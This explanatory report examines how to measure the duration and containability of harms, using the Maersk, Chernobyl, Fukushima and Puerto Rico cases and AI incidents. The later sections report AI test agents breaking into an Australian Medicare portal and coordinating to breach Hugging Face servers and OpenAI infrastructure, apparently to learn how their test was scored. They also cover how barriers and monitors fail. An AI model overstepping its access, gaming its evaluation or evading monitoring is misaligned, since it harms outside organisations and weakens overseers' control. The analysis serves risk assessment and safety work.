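Even the comparison with California's law is uncertain, because that law counts damage to property and loss of property. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Replacing them all, at an assumed $10,000 per server and $1,000 per computer, would have cost $85 million, or roughly 30% of its reported loss. Most of the rest was business lost while its systems were down. California's definition of property includes "intangible property", which could cover the erased data, but a court might decide that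 lost profits are not property. In that case, much of the damage from a large cyberattack would not count towards the $1 billion.

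## How long the harm lasts

The size of Maersk's loss from NotPetya depended on how quickly its staff could rebuild its systems. Duration is how long harm continues, from its onset until recovery, or indefinitely if there is no recovery. People often use the word more loosely. If a company says a cyberattack "lasted three weeks", that could be how long the attacker was in the network, how long customers had no service, or how long engineers took to find the cause.

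### Which clock is running

Suppose an attacker breaks into a water company's computers on 1 March. On 11 March the attacker starts adding too much of a treatment chemical to the water. The company notices on 14 March and shuts the attacker out on 16 March. It then has to flush the pipes, and the water is not safe to drink until 15 April. Twenty people are left with permanent kidney damage.

| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length here |
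|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Attacker gets in | First harm occurs | 10 days |
| Detection | First harm occurs | Company notices | 3 days |
| Stopping the cause | Company notices | Attacker loses access | 2 days |
| Recovery | Attacker loses access | Water is safe again | 30 days |
| Lasting damage | Water is safe again | Last injured person recovers or dies | Decades |

The attacker had access for 15 days, and the town lacked safe water for 35. Security specialists usually measure detection time from the break-in, which would give 13 days here instead of 3. The 13-day figure is better for judging the company's security, but the attacker did no harm in the first ten days, so those days shouldn't count towards the impact.

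The start and end of a real incident are harder to define. OpenAI published a timeline of an outage that began at 11:36 PM on 9 June 2025 and set off alerts immediately. The worst disruption ran from 2 AM to 8 AM the next day, by which time most systems were working, and engineers restored the rest by 3 PM. The outage lasted 6 hours, about 8½ hours or about 15½ hours, depending on which of these events count as its start and end.

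Detection can also fail because the monitoring has broken. In November 2025, OpenAI split up one of its services and misconfigured part of it, so the new service dropped some audit logs, which record activity in customers' accounts. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and the company opened an incident only on 19 February 2026, after customers complained. Investigators use logs to work out when an incident started, so missing logs can make the other intervals impossible to measure.

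Some insurers want companies to estimate these intervals in advance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures AI agents. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, it suggested tracking the time needed to "detect, contain, reverse, or reconcile" an agent's mistakes. For example, a bank might reverse a mistaken payment in an hour and then spend weeks working out who owes what to whom.

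### Person-days and lost service

An assessor can combine how long a disruption lasts with how many people it affects by counting person-days, which is the number of people who lose a service multiplied by the average number of days each goes without it. For example, 2 million people losing running water for 3 days and 20,000 people losing it for 300 days both amount to 6 million person-days.

Person-days give every day the same weight, but harm often gets worse once reserves run out. Most households can manage for three days on bottled water, but ten months without running water would force many of them to leave their homes. A hospital with four days of generator fuel might come through a three-day blackout almost unharmed but lose patients on the fifth day of a longer one.

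Services can also fail partially and return gradually. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, proposed a measure of earthquake damage that allows for this. They plot the quality of a service, *Q*, from 0 to 100% over time. The earthquake strikes at time *t*₀, and the service is back to 100% at time *t*₁. The loss of resilience is the area between the curve and the 100% line:

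loss of resilience = ∫ [100% − *Q*(*t*)] d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁

If *t* is in days, the answer comes out in service-days, where one service-day is the complete loss of the service for a day.

If an attack cuts a region's electricity supply to 40% of normal and engineers restore it at an even rate over 10 days, the lost area is a triangle 60% high and 10 days wide, or ½ × 0.6 × 10 = 3 service-days. If nobody can find the fault for the first 10 days, the supply stays at 40% for that time before the same repair begins. This adds a rectangle of 0.6 × 10 = 6 service-days, for a total of 9. The disruption lasts twice as long but the loss is three times as large, because the supply is at its lowest throughout the extra days.

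The integral has some of the same weaknesses as person-days. Three days of total blackout also come to 3 service-days, but a grid at 40% can keep hospitals and water pumps running. And the calculation assumes that service eventually returns to normal. If the supply in the first case recovers only to 95%, the loss over the first 10 days is 3.25 service-days, and the missing 5% adds another 18.25 every year. After 65 more days, the small permanent shortfall has added as much loss as the first 10 days.

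### A long blackout and two evacuations

Hurricane Maria cut power to all of Puerto Rico's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers in September 2017, and the utility took almost eleven months to reconnect them all. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in *The World's Second Largest Blackout* (2018) that customers had lost 3.4 billion hours of electricity by mid-April 2018. That averages about 94 days per customer, so assuming that every customer lost power for eleven months would overstate the loss more than threefold.

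*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018), the household survey that estimated 4,645 excess deaths, also found that households had gone without electricity for an average of 84 days by the end of December. Only 102 days had passed since the hurricane, so the survey could not record any outage as longer than that. The 84-day average is therefore a minimum, as is any duration measured by a study that ends before recovery.

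Evacuation after a nuclear accident involves at least two lengths of time: how long people wait to leave and how long they stay away. At Chernobyl, buses took people out of the town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April 1986, about 36 hours after the explosion. Siu and colleagues' comparison of three nuclear accidents says the Chernobyl evacuation started after 10.5 hours, so either the two figures refer to different events or one of them is wrong.

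The land around Chernobyl is still recovering from the 1986 accident. The authorities moved about 115,000 people that year and another 220,000 in later years, and most of the land closest to the reactor remains closed to settlement. About 40% of the caesium-137 remains after 40 years, and it takes a century to fall to a tenth of the original amount. The land may therefore need a century or more to recover, although most of the people who were moved made new homes elsewhere long ago and few are still waiting to return.

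Fukushima Prefecture's count of evacuees peaked at about 165,000 in 2012 and had fallen to about 25,000 by 2025. If the count had fallen evenly over those 13 years, it would have averaged 95,000, for a total of about 1.2 million person-years away from home. The true total is probably lower, because the count fell fastest in the first half of the period. But some people left the count because they had settled elsewhere, and they may still consider themselves displaced.

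The end of an evacuation order is a poor measure of recovery. The town of Namie had about 21,000 residents before the Fukushima nuclear accident. The government reopened part of it in March 2017, and several years later only about 2,000 people lived there, some of them newcomers.

Long displacement was also harmful in itself. Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, many of them among elderly people whose care the evacuation had disrupted. In *J-value assessment of relocation measures*, Waddington and colleagues (2017) compared the cost of relocation with the life expectancy it saved, and concluded that long-term relocation was justified for no one at Fukushima and for at most 22% of the people moved after Chernobyl. The officials had to decide with much less information, and the method assigns a monetary value to life expectancy that others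 might set higher. Still, the length of an evacuation is partly a choice, so an assessor can't predict it from radiation levels alone.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The AI incident with the best-documented timeline is a breach that did little damage. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, by having it research public spending on medicines. When Australian government websites blocked its access to some of the data, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files.

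OpenAI told the government about a breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The breach took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, and notified the government 30 days after that, on 10 September.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The times in this table are Australian, and the date of the public announcement comes from *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

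| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
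| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The widely reported figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. With both times converted to Australian time, the delay was just under 83 days. One day makes little difference here, but it would matter under a 72-hour deadline like New York's.

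OpenAI said it spent the month between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Nearly 36 more hours passed before anyone read the report, because OpenAI sent it to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, which the agency checked once a day. The government had not detected the breach on its own, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

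How long the cause lasted is harder to say, because it depends on whether an assessor is interested in the agent or in the portal's security. The agent seems to have broken in and taken the files within about an hour, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had kept any access. But the flaw it used lasted at least 87 days after the break-in, until Services Australia began working on it on 14 September, and someone else could have found it in the meantime.

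Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records. The 54-day delay is therefore evidence of how long a more damaging breach might have gone unnoticed, not of how much harm this one did. The same delay would be far more harmful in an incident that can spread before anyone detects it.

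The Australian government later accepted all the recommendations of a review into the breach, including mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* says there were 18 recommendations and that reports would be due by fixed deadlines. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

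OpenAI says it has become faster. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and had notified New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026). The comparable figure for Medicare is 84 days if the 48 hours ran from the access, or 30 days if they ran from its discovery.

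### Speed and irreversibility in the EU Code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for companies to consider how quickly a risk can materialise and how hard its effects are to reverse when they identify risks. A risk has "high velocity" if it can materialise quickly enough to outpace the defences against it. It is "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it causes persistent changes that would take extraordinary effort, resources or time to reverse, or that are permanent. The Code does not specify a number of days for either category.

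It does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents in which a company's model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

The deadline for irreversible disruption is two days, shorter than the deadline for a death. But two days after a power grid fails, its engineers may not know whether the damage is permanent. A literal reading of the rule would also exclude an eleven-month blackout, because the power eventually came back.

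Each deadline runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved. If the five-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 16 August instead of 10 September. The 54 days before detection would not have broken the rule.

Companies also have to report when an incident started and ended, with estimates if the exact dates are unclear. These dates could eventually give assessors the record of durations that they now lack. But assessors would need to keep the end date separate from the date a company declares an incident "resolved". Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the remaining risk. In the water company example, the incident could be resolved while 20 people still needed treatment for their kidneys.

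### Harm without a recovery date

Some harms are permanent. Nobody can bring back the dead or an extinct species, and a company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it works) cannot recall the copies other people have made.

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from personal and local through global to "trans-generational" (many generations) and "pan-generational" (almost all future generations). Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and crushing. An existential catastrophe is pan-generational and crushing. It either ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become.

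The grid shows why a long harm can matter more than a larger short one, but it is awkward for measurement because scope combines the number of people with the number of years. The contamination around Chernobyl is a local harm that will last for generations, so it does not clearly fit any row. Severity also overlaps with duration, since Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life as crushing. An assessor could avoid both problems by recording the number of people affected, the number of years and the severity separately.

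Bostrom draws on a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. In a population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Yet Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

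Bostrom estimates how many future lives extinction could prevent. If a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived about 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation.

That number depends on a population forecast for a billion years, and on the view that it is a loss if people who might have lived are never born. Many philosophers reject that view, at least when it treats never being born as equivalent to dying early. They can still think extinction is worse than the death toll alone suggests, for example because it would end every project that living people hope will outlast them, but that reason doesn't provide a way to calculate how much worse.

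### Time horizons and discount rates

An assessor who wants to put a lasting harm into dollars has to decide how many years to count and how much weight to give to the later ones. Economists usually reduce the weight by a fixed percentage each year, called the discount rate, *r*. A harm of size *H* that occurs *t* years from now has a present value of

*H* ÷ (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

If the same harm recurs at the end of every year forever, the present values add up to *H* ÷ *r*. The table applies this to a harm of $1 billion a year, such as a permanent loss of farmland.

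| Discount rate | First 10 years | First 100 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $100 billion | No limit |
| 1% | $9.5 billion | $63 billion | $100 billion |
| 3% | $8.5 billion | $31.6 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 7% | $7.0 billion | $14.3 billion | $14.3 billion |

The discount rate and the number of years counted can change which event ranks as worse. At a 3% discount rate, this permanent harm is worse than a disaster that costs $20 billion today and leaves no lasting damage, but at 7% the one-off disaster is worse. If the assessor stops counting after 10 years, the one-off disaster is worse at every rate in the table, including zero.

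The US government's 2003 guidance on regulation, which President Trump ordered back into force in 2025, uses discount rates of both 3% and 7%. It also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when the effects fall on future generations.

There are good reasons to discount money. People in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them, and money invested today can grow to pay for later damage. Economists often express the rate with a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey:

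*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *δ* is any preference for the present only because it comes sooner. The British government's 2006 Stern Review of climate change used 0.1% for *δ*, 1 for *η* and about 1.3% for *g*, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%.

A catastrophe could change the growth rate. If people became 1% poorer every year afterwards, the same formula would give a discount rate of 0.1% − 1% = −0.9%, and harm in later years would count for more than harm today. An assessor who discounts the aftermath of a collapse at a rate based on normal growth assumes that the collapse did not affect growth.

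Discounting deaths is much more controversial. At 3%, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now. Parfit pointed out that at 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Ramsey thought it indefensible to care less about people merely because they live later. A small *δ* can still make sense as an allowance for the chance that humanity will die out for some other reason, which is why the Stern Review chose 0.1%.

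### Whether irreversibility belongs in the total

Because the time horizon and discount rate can reverse a ranking, some assessors would prefer to report irreversibility separately. Readers could then see that a harm is permanent without having to accept a particular discount rate. Separate reporting also keeps one extreme scenario from dominating the comparison. With no discounting and no time horizon, a permanent harm of any size has an unlimited total, so even a tiny probability of it would outweigh every temporary disaster.

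Irreversible decisions also take away the chance to act on what is learned later. Suppose a company is considering whether to publish a model's weights. There is an 80% chance that publication would bring $100 million in benefits and a 20% chance that it would do $300 million of harm. The expected value of publishing now is (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = $20 million. If a year of testing would reveal which case is true, at a cost of $10 million, the company could wait and publish only if the model proved safe. The expected value of waiting is (0.8 × 100) − 10 = $70 million. If the company could recall every copy before any harm occurred, it would have much less reason to wait.

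Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the general form of this argument for decisions such as flooding a valley for a dam. Their result supports giving extra weight to irreversibility, but that weight can still be included in the total, since the $70 million is itself an expected value. The first calculation was wrong because it left out the option of waiting.

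There are also practical reasons to include irreversibility in expected loss. A government with a limited budget has to compare permanent harms with temporary ones, and labeling a harm "irreversible" does not help it choose between preventing a small permanent loss and preventing a huge temporary one. The label also applies to almost anything. Cass Sunstein noted in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that any death is irreversible, and so is any act described narrowly enough. Finally, if the total already includes the later years of a harm, adding a penalty for permanence would count them twice.

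The case for including duration in the total is strongest where the harm has a natural unit and the ranking stays the same under any reasonable discount rate. For a harm like human extinction, the total would mostly reflect the assessor's assumptions about the distant future, so it is more honest to report duration separately. For harms between these two cases, an assessor can report the loss up to a stated date, the rate at which harm is still occurring on that date, and what it would take to end it. For the grid that recovers only to 95%, the loss would be 3.25 service-days in the first 10 days, then 0.05 per day until someone pays to replace the equipment.

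## How far the harm can be contained

Containment capacity is the ability to stop harm from spreading once it has begun. How long a harm lasts depends partly on how far it spreads. Engineers might replace one burnt-out transformer in a few days, but a fault that destroys a hundred could leave a region short of power for a year.

Containing a harm means limiting how far it spreads once it has started, which is different from preventing it or repairing the damage. In an office building, sound wiring makes a fire less likely, fire doors contain it to one room, and builders repair the room afterwards. A building with bad wiring and good fire doors might have a fire every year but lose only one room each time. Without fire doors, a single fire might destroy the whole building, even if good wiring kept fires to one a century.

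Whether a safeguard counts as prevention or containment depends on which event the assessor is studying. AI developers test risky models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. The sandbox counts as prevention if the event is a model attacking another company, and as containment if the event is a model starting to behave dangerously during a test. An assessor who doesn't first define the event could count the same sandbox twice, once for lowering the likelihood and again for lowering the impact.

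Containment capacity can be measured by the probability that barriers hold once an accident has begun, the extent of the harm when it stops spreading, and how fast the response is relative to the spread.

### Barriers and shared causes

Suppose a dangerous program has to get past three barriers to leave a company's network, and each barrier fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

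Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. The shared cause has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and each barrier fails for its own reasons with a probability of 0.095. The chance that all three fail is then:

0.005 + 0.095³ ≈ 0.006

If one power cut can disable every barrier at once, nothing stops the program in about six of every 1,000 accidents, compared with about one in 1,000 if the barriers fail independently. The power cut causes only one in 20 of each barrier's failures, but about 85% of the cases in which nothing stops the program. If a contained accident costs $1 million and an uncontained one costs $10 billion, the power cut raises the average cost of an accident from about $11 million to about $60 million.

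This is the same common cause failure that can disable both of a reactor's emergency pumps. Adding a fourth barrier on the same power supply would lower the chance of total failure only from 5.9 to 5.1 in 1,000, and no number of further barriers on that supply could bring it below 5 in 1,000. Giving the three barriers separate power supplies, so that only 1% of their failures share a cause, would lower it to about 2 in 1,000.

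Chemical engineers developed a method called layers of protection analysis in the 1990s to do this arithmetic for one accident at a time. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. Here is an invented example for a fuel tank:

| Step | Chance that it fails | How often the accident gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| A pump overfills the tank | | Once in 10 years |
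| An alarm alerts the operator | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| A valve shuts off the pump | 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 years |
| A wall around the tank holds the spill | 1 in 100 | Once in a million years |

The alarm and the valve prevent spills. The wall would contain 99% of the spills that still happened, whether they came once a year or once every 10,000 years.

Analysts count a safeguard as a separate layer only if it works independently of the others and somebody can check that it works. If the alarm and the valve relied on the same fuel gauge, an analyst might count only the valve, and the estimated frequency of an uncontained spill would rise to once in 100,000 years.

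AI developers would find it hard to meet these conditions. In its report on the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI calls for overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks, and warns against treating any single control as fully robust. But if a developer uses one copy of an AI model to do a task, a second to watch for bad behaviour and a third to investigate alarms, a blind spot in the model could cause all three to fail.

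Failure rates are also hard to estimate for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. A modern AI model does not divide into such parts, and it may fail in ways that nobody had listed. Unlike spilled fuel, it may also search for gaps in whatever contains it.

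An AI system can also make many attempts. If a barrier stops nine out of ten attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets through. Even if an attempt has only a one in 1,000 chance of getting past three barriers, 1,200 agents trying once each would have a 70% chance of at least one success.

In practice, attempts to get past a barrier are unlikely to be independent, because a barrier with no gap stops every agent, and an agent that finds a gap can tell the others. To estimate containment capacity, the assessor therefore needs the probability that the barriers hold for the whole event, not just a failure rate per attempt.

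### Growth against response time

If each affected system can affect others, the harm may double at regular intervals. With a doubling time *d*, one affected system becomes

*N* = 2^(*t*/*d*)

after a time *t*. If *d* is six hours, there are 16 affected systems after one day, 256 after two and 4,096 after three. Stopping the spread at the end of the second day instead of the first means cleaning up 16 times as many.

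If an attack starts with one system and spreads by doubling, the number of systems affected depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time. An attack that doubles every three hours affects 256 systems after one day, the same number as one that doubles every six hours affects after two days. A company that halves its response time gains nothing if attacks also become twice as fast.

Stopping the spread also takes staff. Suppose the number of affected systems starts at one and doubles every six hours, and a team can clean 10 systems an hour. After one day, 16 systems are affected and the spread is adding about two an hour, so the team can clear them all in under two hours. After two days, 256 are affected and the spread is adding about 30 an hour, so the team never catches up. The break-even point is about 87 systems, which the spread reaches after 39 hours. A team that starts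 an hour or two before then will contain the spread slowly, but a team that starts any later than 39 hours can't contain it.

The doubling has to stop when the attack runs out of systems with the flaw it exploits. If there are only 10,000 such systems, the attack could reach almost all of them within about 80 hours. After that, responders can repair the damage but can no longer limit the spread.

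Some attacks happen too fast for anyone to respond. Andy Greenberg reports that the NotPetya malware brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Against an attack that fast, only barriers already in place can help, such as dividing a network into sections with restricted access between them.

Epidemiologists measure how readily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. To stop an epidemic with an *R* of 3, health officials have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections (1 − 1/*R*). For a computer attack, *R* would be the average number of systems to which each affected system spreads the attack. Patching a randomly chosen half of the vulnerable systems would lower an *R* of 3 to about 1.5, so the attack would still grow.

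How far *R* falls below 1 also affects the total number of cases. Each existing case leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) cases, counting itself. If 100 people are infected when controls start, an *R* of 0.8 leads to about 500 cases in total and an *R* of 0.5 to about 200.

The reproduction number, *R*, does not measure how fast harm spreads. With an *R* of 2, an outbreak takes ten rounds of infection to go from one new case per round to about 1,000. That gives officials 50 days to act if each round takes five days, but only two and a half days if each round takes six hours. An assessor therefore needs *R* to judge whether a response is strong enough, and the doubling time to judge whether it is fast enough.

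*R* is also an average, and a few cases may cause most of the spread. Most office computers would pass an attack to few or no other companies, but NotPetya spread to companies around the world from one supplier of accounting software.

### Shutdown, blocking, patching and recall

Most leading AI companies host their best models on computers they control, and users send requests over the internet without holding a copy. The company can therefore shut a model down for everyone at once, if it can find every copy it is running. A shutdown stops the model from taking new actions, but it doesn't retrieve stolen data or remove programs the model has left on other people's machines. A shutdown can also do harm, so a company whose model helps run hospitals might hesitate for hours before switching it off.

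A company can block individual accounts without cutting off other users, but it has to identify the right accounts, and the people behind them can open new ones or move to a competitor's model. If an attack is already spreading without the model's help, blocking the attacker may not affect the spread.

Patching victims' systems works even if nobody knows who the attacker is. It is usually slow, because each victim has to learn of the flaw, test the repair and install it. It also has to be nearly complete. If the number of affected systems doubles every six hours, cleaning 90% of them without closing the flaw sets the attack back by only about 20 hours.

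None of these measures can take back a model once the developer has published its weights. Anyone can download the weights and load them on other computers, as Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) explains. If 5,000 people download a model before the developer withdraws it, and 99% of them delete their copies, the other 50 can still run it, alter its safeguards or publish it again. The same applies if somebody steals the weights.

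Two models can score the same on a test of dangerous capabilities but differ greatly in how well their harm can be contained, if a company hosts one and the weights of the other are published. For the hosted model, the assessor estimates how quickly the company would notice misuse and shut the model down. The chance of successfully recalling the published model is close to zero, so containment depends on the potential victims and on whoever controls the materials an attacker needs.

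Published weights can help defenders too. In July 2026, Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, investigated an attack on its systems. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests because the logs it submitted were full of attack code. It ran a published model on its own computers instead and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), finished in hours work that would usually take days. Published weights can therefore speed up the response to an attack, but this does not make a dangerous model easier to recall.

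### The Hugging Face incident

The attackers turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

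| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack on Hugging Face began |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, but they let the test continue | −14 |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes an affected system offline and adds restrictions | −6 to −5 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | −3 |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | 5 |
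| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and begins to contain them | 9 |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that the main model and its relatives are shut down | 12 |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 18 |

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories, Axios reports. They also got into two other outside environments and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems. The known extent of an incident often grows after the first reports. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it was still checking whether customer data was affected. It later confirmed that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based on NBC News reporting.

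A count of servers is also hard to interpret without a total. Here, 41 would mean an almost complete failure of containment if Hugging Face had 50 such servers, but a small breach if it had 50,000. How far the harm can spread also depends on what the servers connect to. Exame reports that Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, so tampering with its public models could have spread the harm very widely. The company found no sign of tampering.

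The attack's limited extent is not evidence that OpenAI responded quickly. An attack that spread to twice as many systems every six hours would double 36 times in nine days, enough to reach tens of billions of systems if that many existed. This attack stayed small partly because of the agents' aim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face had also removed them from its systems by 16 July, four days before OpenAI acted.

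The incident was still getting worse inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Agents running a second internal model gained administrator access to one of the affected systems the same day, so shutting down only the first model would not have been enough to contain the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and closed 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

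OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July and the agents were on the internet a day later, although the restrictions of 5–6 July had appeared to contain them. An assessor who treated the incident as contained on 6 July would have wrongly concluded that the response took one day from the alert on 5 July.

The rise in the number of agents doesn't give a growth rate that an assessor could apply to another attack, because OpenAI had already started all the agents, and they joined from a fixed pool instead of copying themselves. In this attack, going from one agent to 700 would require a doubling about every six hours, based on the duration of about two and a half days given in California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the incident. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are estimates, because some activity went unrecorded and the investigators used AI agents to help examine a huge volume of logs.

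### Anthropic's test breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company.

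In the remaining run, a model published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of these belonged to a security company, which the model then broke into further. Anthropic's count of three affected organisations includes that company but apparently not the owners of the other 14 systems, so the count depends on whether running the package is enough to qualify as affected.

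The software registry's automatic security systems removed the package, so the spread stopped long before Anthropic knew about it. At 15 systems an hour, the package would have reached 360 in a day, though probably fewer in practice, because some of the 15 were automated scanners that check new packages soon after they appear.

Anthropic took much longer than the registry to notice anything. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, when the first signs appeared, and found the incidents the next day, roughly three to four months after the earliest one in April. It began notifying the organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the breach.

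The first search also missed a set of test sessions, so Anthropic did not find a fourth incident until August, at least six months after it happened in January. Anthropic announced the incident on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. It has since hired METR to investigate.

The incidents that companies disclose may not be typical. According to SGGP, California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times but made only 27 of the cases public. Any unpublished cases may be minor ones that OpenAI contained quickly, in which case the public record would understate how well it can contain incidents. But they may also include serious ones that nobody outside the company noticed.

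### Why exercises can overstate containment capacity

In October 2026, OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

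The replay result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitoring would work in a new incident. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the July attack, so the replay tested it on the case it was best prepared for. A recording also cannot react, whereas a running agent might change its behaviour if it noticed the monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. Monitors can help contain harm only when they are switched on, and the article adds that OpenAI did not have these switched on for the cyber tests in July.

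The replay also measured only the time until the alert. OpenAI had an alert on 27 June, but its staff investigated and decided not to stop the test. In a real event, people have to weigh a possible false alarm against an expensive interruption, whereas in an exercise they usually know that the alarm matters and that they will lose nothing by stopping the system. When OpenAI paused its most advanced training after another breach in September, the pause lasted 11 days.

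The September breach is better evidence than the replay because it was real and unplanned. A model reached the internet during training, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. An attack that doubled every six hours would grow by less than 4% in those 18 minutes, but that delay would be far too long against one as fast as NotPetya. The breach also involved only one model, which is an easier problem than 700 agents working together.

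How well an attack is contained can depend as much on when it happens as on technology. The attack on Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. An exercise held during weekday working hours would not have revealed the problem with weekend alerts.

Tests can also overstate the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models in these incidents without some of the safeguards on their public products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the settings it uses for ChatGPT, and Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did. These are the companies' own findings, and they mostly concern how likely a breach is to start, so they are weaker evidence about how far one would spread.

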